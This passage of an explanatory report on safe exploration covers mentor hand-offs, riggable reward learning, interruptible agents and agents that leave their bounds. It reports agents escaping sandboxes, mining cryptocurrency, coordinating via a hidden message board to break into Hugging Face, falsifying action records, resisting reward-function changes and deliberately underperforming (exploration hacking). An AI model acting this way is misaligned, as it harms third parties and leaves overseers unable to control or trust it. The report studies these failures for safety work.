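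The second rule is for safety. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to a future in which every reward is −L. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1) · p, which falls to −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent must hand over to the mentor once it assigns such a future a probability of 0.2%.

The third rule lets the agent discover good strategies that only the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen use this schedule:

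η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6 · (1 − γ))

The discount factor γ is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. If only these random calls count, a mentor acts on a share ηH / (1 − η + ηH) of the steps around step t. With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Step | Chance of starting a spell | Length of the spell | Share of steps on which a mentor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
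| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

An agent that acts once a second takes nearly 12 days to reach a million steps and about 32 years to reach a billion. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the mentors' share goes to zero, but this agent would need a mentor more than a quarter of the time for most of a human career. An agent that looks less far ahead needs less help. With γ = 0.9, the shares are 19%, 3% and 0.5%.

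According to the capability theorem, the agent learns to do at least as well as its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never picks. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the best of the remaining mentors would do noticeably better than the agent grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment and that true rewards are never negative.

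The theorem's constants are large. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, none of which can exceed 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T anyway. With γ = 0.99, one term of the bound is 25 · T^(2/3) · ln T, which is larger than T until about 100 million steps, so the bound is no use before then. Other terms grow with the square of L + 1, so a more cautious agent must run longer before the bound becomes useful.

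As with Mentee, the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so the capability theorem doesn't count files the agent has already lost. The other theorem covers protecting files from loss.

**The safety theorem.** If L is large enough, the agent never causes a simple event for the first time while it is acting for itself. A mentor has to cause it first. The argument goes as follows:

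1. Take a simple event that has never happened, such as a permanent deletion on this drive.
2. The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can simulate. One of these behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens and then gives −L forever.
3. Nothing the agent sees before the event is evidence against this environment. Its probability therefore stays above roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event.
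4. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, any action that would cause the event has an expected value of −1 or less.
5. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses one that would cause the event.

Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the same kind of imagined punishment keeps an agent on a bad policy forever. Here, a mentor can take the feared action first, and the agent learns from the result. The agent's prior also includes everything a program can simulate, so the agent can't make the mistake of the file assistant whose prior left out irreplaceable files.

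Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that the designer needs. A larger L also makes the agent call for help more often. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of safety calls over the agent's whole life is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With γ = 0.99 and w = 1/1,000, and leaving out the constant C, protection against events that take 10 bits to describe allows up to about 700,000 calls. For events of 20 bits, the limit is about 720 million.

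The protection also weakens once an event has happened. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n · log₂²(n + 1) is greater than L · 2^(−K−C). If the right-hand side is 100, mentors must cause the first nine occurrences, and the agent may cause the tenth. A mentor who permanently deletes a few worthless files could therefore make it possible for the agent to delete valuable ones, unless "deletes a valuable file" is itself simple enough to count as a separate event.

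If short programs describe all the mentors, "an action that no mentor would take" is also a simple event, and the agent never takes such an action. A short program can't describe a person, so with human mentors the designer has to rely on the disasters themselves being easy to describe.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this is far from a working system. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior covers too many environments. They hope neural networks can approximate it, since some evidence suggests that these networks are also biased towards simple explanations, but they have not tested this. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If a breakthrough involves a simple event that no mentor can bring about, the agent won't bring it about either. More adventurous mentors would help if someone could prove them safe.

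### How much depends on the mentor

All these designs move the risk from the agent's exploration to the mentor's judgement. Suppose a mentor makes an irreversible mistake once in 100,000 decisions. Under the bounds of Plaut and colleagues, an agent with one feature asks roughly 32,000 questions in a million steps, so there is a 27% chance of at least one such mistake. An agent with ten features asks 534,000 questions, which raises the chance to over 99%. A Golden Handcuffs agent with γ = 0.99 would leave more than 700,000 of its first million steps to mentors, who would make about seven such mistakes.

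The regret bounds don't include these losses, because they measure the agent against the mentor. Tiredness can also violate an assumption in Plaut and colleagues' proof, which treats the mentor's action as a fixed function of the state. A tired person may answer the 30,000th question differently from the first, even if the two are identical. The agent would then be learning a policy that keeps changing.

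Answering questions also takes the mentor a lot of time. At eight seconds per answer, 32,000 questions take about 70 hours, and 534,000 take nearly 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. Plaut and colleagues reply that people already work alongside machines in the most dangerous settings. A doctor may oversee several AI surgeons, or a backup driver may sit in an autonomous car, and either could practically answer occasional requests for help. This is a fair reply for an agent that asks once an hour, but their bounds allow far more questions than that.

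A cheaper option is to use software as the mentor, which Cohen and colleagues allow, as do Ebtekar and Cohen. A simple program that only moves files to the bin can run indefinitely and never destroys anything. The file assistant could learn from it what happens when files go to the bin and how often the owner restores them. The assistant would learn nothing about permanent deletion, as the program's designer intended, but this also means that no space on the drive would be freed.

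Ebtekar and Cohen's mentor needs to know only one safe action, whereas human intervention requires someone who can recognise every dangerous one. The owner may have no more idea than the assistant which of the two unlabelled backup commands destroys the files, but leaving both alone is safe. Sometimes the mentor doesn't know a safe action, and when a server is already half shut down, there may not be one.

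A mentor may also inherit a situation that the agent has already spoiled. A driver who has never skidded may not know how to recover when a car hands over control mid-skid. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety guarantee requires mentors who never cause the bad event, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to study how feasible this is when each mentor inherits what others have done. Their method's random calls to a mentor make such handovers more likely, because a call can come at any moment, including after the agent has deleted the originals and before it has checked the copies.

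Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might create a successor that lacks the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

A designer can test for the more ordinary cases by running the agent in a copy of the environment, interrupting it at random and having the mentor take over from there. If the mentor can't recover from some of these situations, the agent should call for help before it gets into them. The distance rule used by Plaut and colleagues partly does this, because it makes the agent ask before taking an action it has never seen the mentor take in similar circumstances. The threshold rule in Golden Handcuffs also accounts for future disasters, but the discount factor limits how far ahead. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so the agent may not call the mentor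 until it is much closer.

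## Keeping exploration from influencing the principal

An agent explores partly by interacting with the principal, who answers its questions and corrects its mistakes, so a test can change the principal as well as reveal what they want. The owner of the 1,000 files might become more protective of the drive after a trial deletion, or might agree to a clean-up they never wanted because the assistant kept asking. If the agent gains more from one answer than from another, it also has a reason to steer the principal toward that answer.

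### Leading questions

Suppose an assistant thinks its owner is equally likely to want A or B. A is easier to do well, so the assistant scores 10 if it comes to believe the owner wants A and 2 if it comes to believe the owner wants B. A neutral question produces each answer half the time, for an average score of 6. A leading question, such as "You'd like A, wouldn't you?", gets the answer "A" nine times in ten, for an average score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. An assistant that believes the answer regardless of how it asked will therefore ask the leading question.

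Now suppose the assistant understands why people say "A". An owner who wants A always says so, and an owner who wants B says "A" four times out of five to be agreeable. Together, these also produce the answer "A" nine times in ten. Doing A is worth 10 if the owner wants A, doing B is worth 2 if the owner wants B, and doing the wrong one is worth nothing:

| Question | Chance that the owner wants A after saying "A" | Value if the assistant takes answers at face value | Value if it interprets them correctly |
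|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Leading | 56% | 9.2 | 5.2 |

If the assistant asked nothing, it would do A and expect 5. The neutral question raises this by 1 and the leading question by only 0.2, so an assistant that models the answer correctly has no reason to prefer the leading question. Its average belief in A after the leading question is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0, which is still about 0.5.

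This works only if the question doesn't change what the owner wants. Suppose the leading question really persuades people to want A, and the designer has defined success as giving the owner whatever they want afterwards. The answer "A" is then truthful, and even an assistant with a perfect model of its owner can expect 9.2. Making the assistant better at interpreting answers won't solve this, so the designer has to specify which wishes count.

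### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while they are already maximising it. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. They define three properties:

- A process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities.
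- It is **unriggable** if, from every point in the history, this average is the same whatever the agent does next.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

The third property means that, for some fixed probabilities P(R | μ),

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions affect only what it learns about μ. The assistant that takes answers at face value is riggable, because it ends up with A half the time after a neutral question and 90% of the time after a leading one.

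In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals what they think, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

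If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent they ask. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world determines which career is right.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps the rewards, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

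With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a guaranteed loss of reward. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her, because doing so yields 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. Every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabeling of its reward functions. They also proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one over a larger set of environments.

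They then trained agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money in one square and a stethoscope in another. Each step cost 0.1. A standard agent accepted the answer of the first parent it asked, while a "counterfactual" agent treated whatever the mother would say as correct:

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward, if the mother is right | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
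|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second case, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". But until it asks, its learning process assigns "banker" a probability of 50%, so it expects 4.9 from taking the money. A file assistant built this way might avoid asking its owner about a deletion for the same reason.

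The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time, the agent can write one itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward function that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about that function by writing its own. In the leading-question example, the designer could define the owner's wishes as the answer the owner would have given to a neutral question.

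The agent then has to predict something that never happens, and the designer has to define what counts as a neutral question. The owner may also change their mind for a good reason, such as finding a second copy of an archive, and an agent tied to the earlier answer would ignore the change. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to allow later corrections can't rely on this method alone.

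### Testing a driver's reaction

Some researchers have designed machines to test people on purpose. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, developed a method by which an autonomous car edges towards another driver to find out whether they are paying attention. It works as follows:

1. The car gives a probability to each possible state of the driver, such as attentive or distracted.
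2. For each manoeuvre it could make, it predicts how a driver in each state would react. It assumes that drivers do what is best for themselves, according to a reward function learned from recordings in a driving simulator.
3. It picks the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of

   H(b) − H(b′) + λ · r

   where H measures uncertainty, b and b′ are the car's beliefs before and after the reaction, and r is its ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions.
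4. It watches the driver's reaction, updates its beliefs and plans again.

The car came up with three tests: edging into the driver's lane on a highway, braking slightly in front of them, and inching into an intersection. An attentive driver would react, while a distracted one would probably carry on. In simulations, the tests gave more accurate estimates of attentiveness in every situation than passive observation, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. They were also significantly more accurate in a user study where the researchers distracted some drivers with mobile phones.

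The test is informative because distracted drivers don't react, but they are also the most likely to hit the car. Sadigh and colleagues keep the driving reward in the formula partly for safety. However, they set its weight λ by experiment, and a finite penalty for a collision doesn't rule one out. They also modeled distracted drivers by giving collision avoidance less weight, not by recording real ones, and they assumed that drivers know the car's plan in advance.

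To call the test safe, a designer would have to show that the car can withdraw in time even if the driver does nothing, or panics and swerves. The risk per test also has to be very small. Suppose 10% of drivers are distracted, and the car fails to withdraw in time in one of every 10,000 tests on them. That would cause one collision per 100,000 tests overall, or ten a day for a fleet that makes a million tests a day. The fleet could avoid many of these collisions by waiting for a larger gap.

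The method also assumes that the driver's state doesn't change. A sudden movement may make a distracted driver look up, and the car would then conclude that the driver is attentive. That may be true for the next few seconds, but the car would be wrong to rely on it a minute later.

People also adapt over longer periods. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes drivers who started speeding when a system helped them stay in lane, which cancelled out its safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit without consciously deciding to. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that a vehicle that can also ask questions and explain itself helps shape the behaviour it observes. Methods for estimating a driver's attention may therefore stop working when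 the vehicle's help changes the driving task.

Passive observation can mislead an agent, because other people may not be free to show what they want. In a simulation from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that only watched another driver grew more confident that the driver wanted to go no faster than the car's own speed of 19.86 metres per second. A car that braked to block the driver learned that the driver wanted to go faster. It then used this knowledge to influence the driver, whose speed rose by 20%. A designer who approves such a test should therefore also decide what the car may do with the result.

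The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warned that exploratory actions may change the modelled agents' behaviour in unintended ways. Researchers had recognised this almost 20 years earlier but had paid it little attention since. Most methods for choosing experiments assume that each experiment's drawbacks are known beforehand, but the long-term drawbacks of changing how someone behaves usually aren't. After a trial deletion, for example, the owner might start keeping important files where the assistant can't see them, and the assistant would then learn less from the owner's later reactions.

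### Principals who are still learning

The principal may also change without the agent's influence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers best. The service has data only on what the user watches and must infer what they like from that.

If the service knows only that the user's average regret goes to zero, it can learn their favourite but little else. It can predict that they most like whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions over any period loses at most 1 more than the user's own regret. But someone who always watches thrillers may like every genre equally or dislike all the others, and their choices would look the same. Similarly, an owner who always moves old files to the bin may think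 permanent deletion would be just as good, or may think it would be a disaster. The assistant can't tell which by watching, so it should ask.

The service can learn more if the user follows the formula for human choice from the first section and their estimates of what they like become accurate over time. How often they choose each genre then shows how much they like it. For example, suppose β is 1 and the user values thrillers 1 more than comedies, so they eventually choose thrillers 73% of the time. If they chose at random for the first 20 films, the service would estimate the difference in value at about 0.78 after 100 films and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, in favourable cases, the total error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of choices.

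These results assume that the service doesn't affect what the user tries. If it recommended only thrillers after a few early choices, the user might never discover that they liked comedies, and their later choices would seem to confirm the service's first guess that they preferred thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the person who is learning.

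### Interrupting an agent that explores

People need to be able to stop an agent that explores dangerously, but the agent also learns from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

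They want the agent to learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. To do this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule. Two standard algorithms estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and after each step they adjust this estimate towards a target:

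- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In one of their examples, γ is 0.5 and the agent can either stay in a place that earns 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8, or go to a place that earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the place that earns 1, and it earns nothing when interrupted, going there is worth at most 1.75.

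Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to avoid the place where people can interrupt it. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action next, so it still gives going there a value of 2. Safe Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modification of Sarsa, replaces the forced action in its estimates with one drawn from the agent's own policy, and like Q-learning, it learns to go there.

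Both algorithms still have to try every action in every state, which is impossible if people always stop the agent in some states. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes ignore the button. On its nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n, and the button works with probability 1 − c′/√n, where the designer chooses c and c′ between 0 and 1. As n grows, the agent explores less and the probability that the button works approaches 1.

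In the short run, the designer has to choose between a reliable button and a useful guarantee. Suppose c is 1, the agent has two actions, and someone presses the button every time it enters a certain state:

| c′ | Chance that the button fails on the 100th visit | Visits before the agent can expect to have tried a given action once while exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | About 270 million |
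| 0.01 | 0.1% | More than 10^86 |

The proof also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that it has no traps. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker version of the result to an idealised agent in every deterministic environment that a program can simulate. This agent explores at random for longer and longer periods. Its button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. The result shows that the agent won't learn to resist interruption, but it doesn't show that the agent will avoid traps.

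An agent that disregards interruptions also loses some of the best evidence about what its principal wants. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written the correct reward function, so their agent doesn't need this evidence. An agent that is still learning its principal's preferences would have to treat an interruption as evidence about the reward function, but plan as if nobody will interrupt it again. It would also need a correct model of why people interrupt it, or it could gain by influencing when they do.

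### Agents whose goal people can update

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, studies an agent whose principals can replace its reward function through an input terminal. In a simulated car factory, the agent starts with a reward function that favours petrol cars, and the principals plan to upload one that penalises petrol cars after the agent's sixth action. The agent can use a tenth of its resources to lobby for a delay. An ordinary agent did so whenever lobbying had any effect, and if lobbying was effective enough, the principals never made the change.

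Holtman prevents this by adding a balancing term to the reward when the reward function changes. If the agent expected 100 under the old reward function and expects 40 under the new one, it receives an extra 60, so it gains nothing by delaying the change. With this term, the agent never lobbied in the simulations.

Holtman then adds automatic exploration, in which the agent sometimes picks an action at random. The agent remains indifferent to who controls the terminal in future, and its planned actions are still those it would choose if its reward function could never change. But these properties don't restrict its random actions. Lobbying is one of three actions in the factory, so an agent that explores on 3% of steps will lobby on 1% of them by chance. Holtman leaves safe exploration an open problem, although one proposed design suspends random actions whenever something comes within five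 metres of the agent's computer.

Orseau and Armstrong's result allows people to press the button as often as they like, as long as the probability that it works rises to 1. Holtman also says, incorrectly, that the result requires interventions to become rare over time.

An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change may not prepare for a change. In another simulation, the agent's current reward function favoured petrol cars, so it skipped maintenance on its equipment for making electric cars. The equipment broke, and the agent couldn't make electric cars when people wanted them. Holtman solved this by adding a penalty for losing that ability. Because the agent plans as if people won't change their minds, it also has no reason to ask whether they are about to, so they have to tell it through the terminal.

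A designer who wants the agent to seek information could penalise it for uncertainty about its results. Holtman warns that this would also give it a reason to pressure people into being more predictable. A file assistant with such a penalty might push its owner to let it delete everything more than two years old, because a fixed rule is easier to predict than the owner's judgement of each file. The assistant wouldn't pressure the owner about using the terminal, so the owner could still reduce the penalty if it became too strong.

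### Consent to trials

Sadigh and colleagues noted that researchers still had to find out how far people would accept being tested by machines. In the driving test, consent from the passenger, who is the car's principal, wouldn't be enough, because the car tests another driver who hasn't agreed to the test and shares the risk of a collision. Likewise, the owner of a shared drive can't consent to a trial deletion on behalf of colleagues who use the same files.

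An agent that tests only its own principal could ask for permission, but if it benefits from the trial, it has a reason to phrase the question so that the principal says yes. The designer should therefore write the request, and the agent should get no reward for obtaining consent.

Telling people about a trial can also spoil it. An owner who knows the assistant will move a file today will probably check the drive, so their reaction won't show whether they would normally have noticed. The owner could instead agree in advance to a limited set of trials without knowing when each will happen. For example, they might allow the assistant to move up to 20 files to the bin over the next month, provided it lists them all at the end and they can stop the trials at any time.

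This arrangement doesn't suit permanent deletion, because the owner can't judge the risk without knowing which file they might lose. If the assistant shows them the file and they agree to delete it, they have told the assistant what they want, so it no longer needs the trial.

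## Detecting and containing exploration that leaves its bounds

Agreeing to a limited set of trials protects an owner only if the agent keeps to them. So a designer also has to notice when an agent leaves its bounds, the stated or understood limits within which the principal intends it to act. In 2026, developers reported that several language-model agents had left their bounds during training or testing.

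### How reinforcement learning explores

Developers train these agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task many times, and its attempts differ because it picks its words and actions partly at random. A program called a scorer or grader rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Trying different approaches in different attempts is exploration across episodes. On a long task, the agent may also explore within a single attempt by investigating its surroundings.

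One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted in *Look Before You Leap*. It compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R is the reward for an attempt, and A, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt's behavior. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task. Seven stay within bounds, fail and earn 0. The eighth leaves the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent is supposed to work), finds the answer and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the eighth attempt has an advantage of 2.6 and each of the others has −0.38. Training will make the agent more likely to leave the sandbox.

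If a limit is missing from the reward, only the environment can enforce it. The agent tends to find gaps in that enforcement during training because it makes so many attempts. If one attempt in 100,000 breaks the limit by chance, a run of a million attempts will almost certainly include at least one violation.

Impossible tasks are especially harmful because they can only teach the agent to cheat. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing, but if one passes by cheating, the agent learns to cheat.

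A designer can penalize only violations that are detected. Suppose an honest success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and cheating earns 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if a monitor catches it. On an impossible task, cheating earns more on average than an honest attempt unless the monitor catches at least half of the cheats. On a task where honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, catching 20% is enough to remove the advantage of cheating. A larger penalty lowers both percentages, but it also increases what the agent gains by hiding a violation.

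### Agents that left their bounds

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Each training environment ran in its own sandbox. During training, ROME opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers found out because a firewall flagged the traffic. They could not have discovered the behavior from ROME's scores, because its tasks called for neither action.

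Agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did more damage in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the events back to May:

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, and tried to get around the block | The report mentions no response at the time |
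| 12–13 May | Agents that were missing a file left notes for other agents in a shared software store | The report mentions no response at the time |
| 26 May | Agents used the store to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity around that time |
| 27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test set off a security alert | Responders traced the alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
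| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the store crash | Responders found that the agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Tests had resumed on 7 July after some repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day |

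At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found the message board. Those 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

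On 20 September, an agent in a different training run got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. By then the company had better monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

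### What the July agents were trying to learn

The agents' task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Many agents had an impossible version of the task, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not let anyone in. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

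METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

This resembles preference exploration in that the agents did not know the rule that determined their reward and acted to find out. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. A value-of-information calculation that leaves out the harm to Hugging Face shows why investigating could look worthwhile. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the check exists, and a 50% chance that it could fool the check if it understood it. Submitting the flag immediately succeeds with probability 0.1. Investigating first raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

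But these agents were pursuing task scores, not trying to find out what OpenAI wanted. They studied the scorer to make a cheat look like a proper solution, and METR found that they joined the attack though they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. This is capability exploration, and it closely resembles Hubinger's example of an agent with a fixed goal that explores only to reach it faster.

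An agent's response to its principal's objection can help show whether it is exploring preferences or only seeking a higher score. An agent exploring preferences has no reason to continue once the objection has answered its question, but one that only wants a higher score may treat the objection as another obstacle. The July agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

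METR based its conclusions about motives on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why they acted. Three people also had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the report states that it mentions every important redaction.

### Faulty environments or faulty rewards

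One explanation for these cases is that the environments were badly set up. The agents that started looking for cheats usually had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not meant to set in either May or July. A shared software store let supposedly isolated agents contact each other. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it maintains in its report that the protections on its released products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The September breach also depended on a configuration error.

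The other explanation is that training had rewarded the agents for getting results by any means that worked. The agents in May cheated while working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, so the problem was not limited to cybersecurity tests. In Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, suggests that this points to a deeper cause and compares the agents to a pupil who copies in every class.

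The problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an earlier METR report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI also cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the explanation from OpenAI's head of safety systems that the model continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

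The two explanations are compatible and may be connected. According to OpenAI's report, the internal research model behind most of the July attack was trained during the period when agents could use the first message board and its route to the internet. If attempts that used them scored higher, the model would have learned to exploit this fault in its environment, and repairing the software store afterwards would not have removed the habit. The report doesn't establish that this happened.

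Still, environmental faults can't fully explain why agents took actions they recognised as out of scope. The faults made those actions possible, but training, or something the model brought to it, must explain why the agents took them. METR's investigation could not settle how far training was responsible, because the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope. The Decoder reported that, before publishing its findings, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

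A developer could test the two explanations by giving the same model possible and impossible versions of a task in a sealed copy of the environment, with a harmless decoy in place of the gap. If the model uses the decoy only when the task is impossible, repairing tasks will help a great deal. If it also uses the decoy when an honest solution is available, the developer has to change what training rewards. Running the test before and after a training run would show whether that run made the model more likely to use the decoy.

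### Rewarding exploration itself

Some researchers want agents to explore more. Ye and colleagues observed that language-model agents in unfamiliar surroundings often act on what they learned in training without first checking how things work. Ordinary training on tasks didn't fix this, because it produced narrow, repetitive behaviour. Their remedy is to reward exploration directly. They list facts that a good explorer should discover about an environment, such as where objects are and what they can do, and define the reward as

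coverage = facts discovered / facts on the list

Training alternates between attempts rewarded this way and attempts rewarded for completing a task. In a new environment, the agent first explores for a fixed number of steps without a task, then summarises what it has found and uses the summary while it works. In text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and crafting, agents trained to explore covered more of the environment and did better on their tasks.

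An agent can safely try everything in these simulations, and the coverage reward has no penalty for damage. Suppose the file assistant's list has 20 facts, and the only way to discover the last one is to delete a file permanently. In each of seven attempts, the agent discovers 19 facts and earns 0.95. In the eighth, it also deletes a file and earns 1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so despite the small difference in reward, the eighth attempt gets an advantage of 2.6, the same as if it alone had passed and the others had failed.

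A designer could remove such facts from the list or have the agent explore a disposable copy of the drive. Either way, the agent would learn what the commands do, but it would still have to ask which files the owner needs.

### Agents that avoid exploring

An agent can also escape its designer's control by exploring less. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result of training. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, 99.7% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If it deliberately lowers its success rate to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups will, so training will rarely have a success to reinforce.

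Jang and colleagues distinguish forms of this by what the developer would see:

| What the agent does | What happens to the reward |
|---|---|
| Avoids every high-reward behaviour | It stays flat, and the run seems to have failed |
| Improves, but steers towards a mediocre policy | It rises and then levels off too early |
| Earns high rewards while avoiding the behaviour the developer wanted | It rises as expected |

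The last form is the hardest to spot. For example, a file assistant that had acquired a preference for permanent deletion might tidy drives well in training but never move files to the bin. Training then could not reinforce using the bin, even though the owner would have preferred it.

To test whether exploration hacking is possible, Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks. Further reinforcement learning failed to bring out the hidden abilities, although the models still did well on related tasks. Other models that had not been trained to underperform sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when this information came from the environment than when it came from the developer's instructions.

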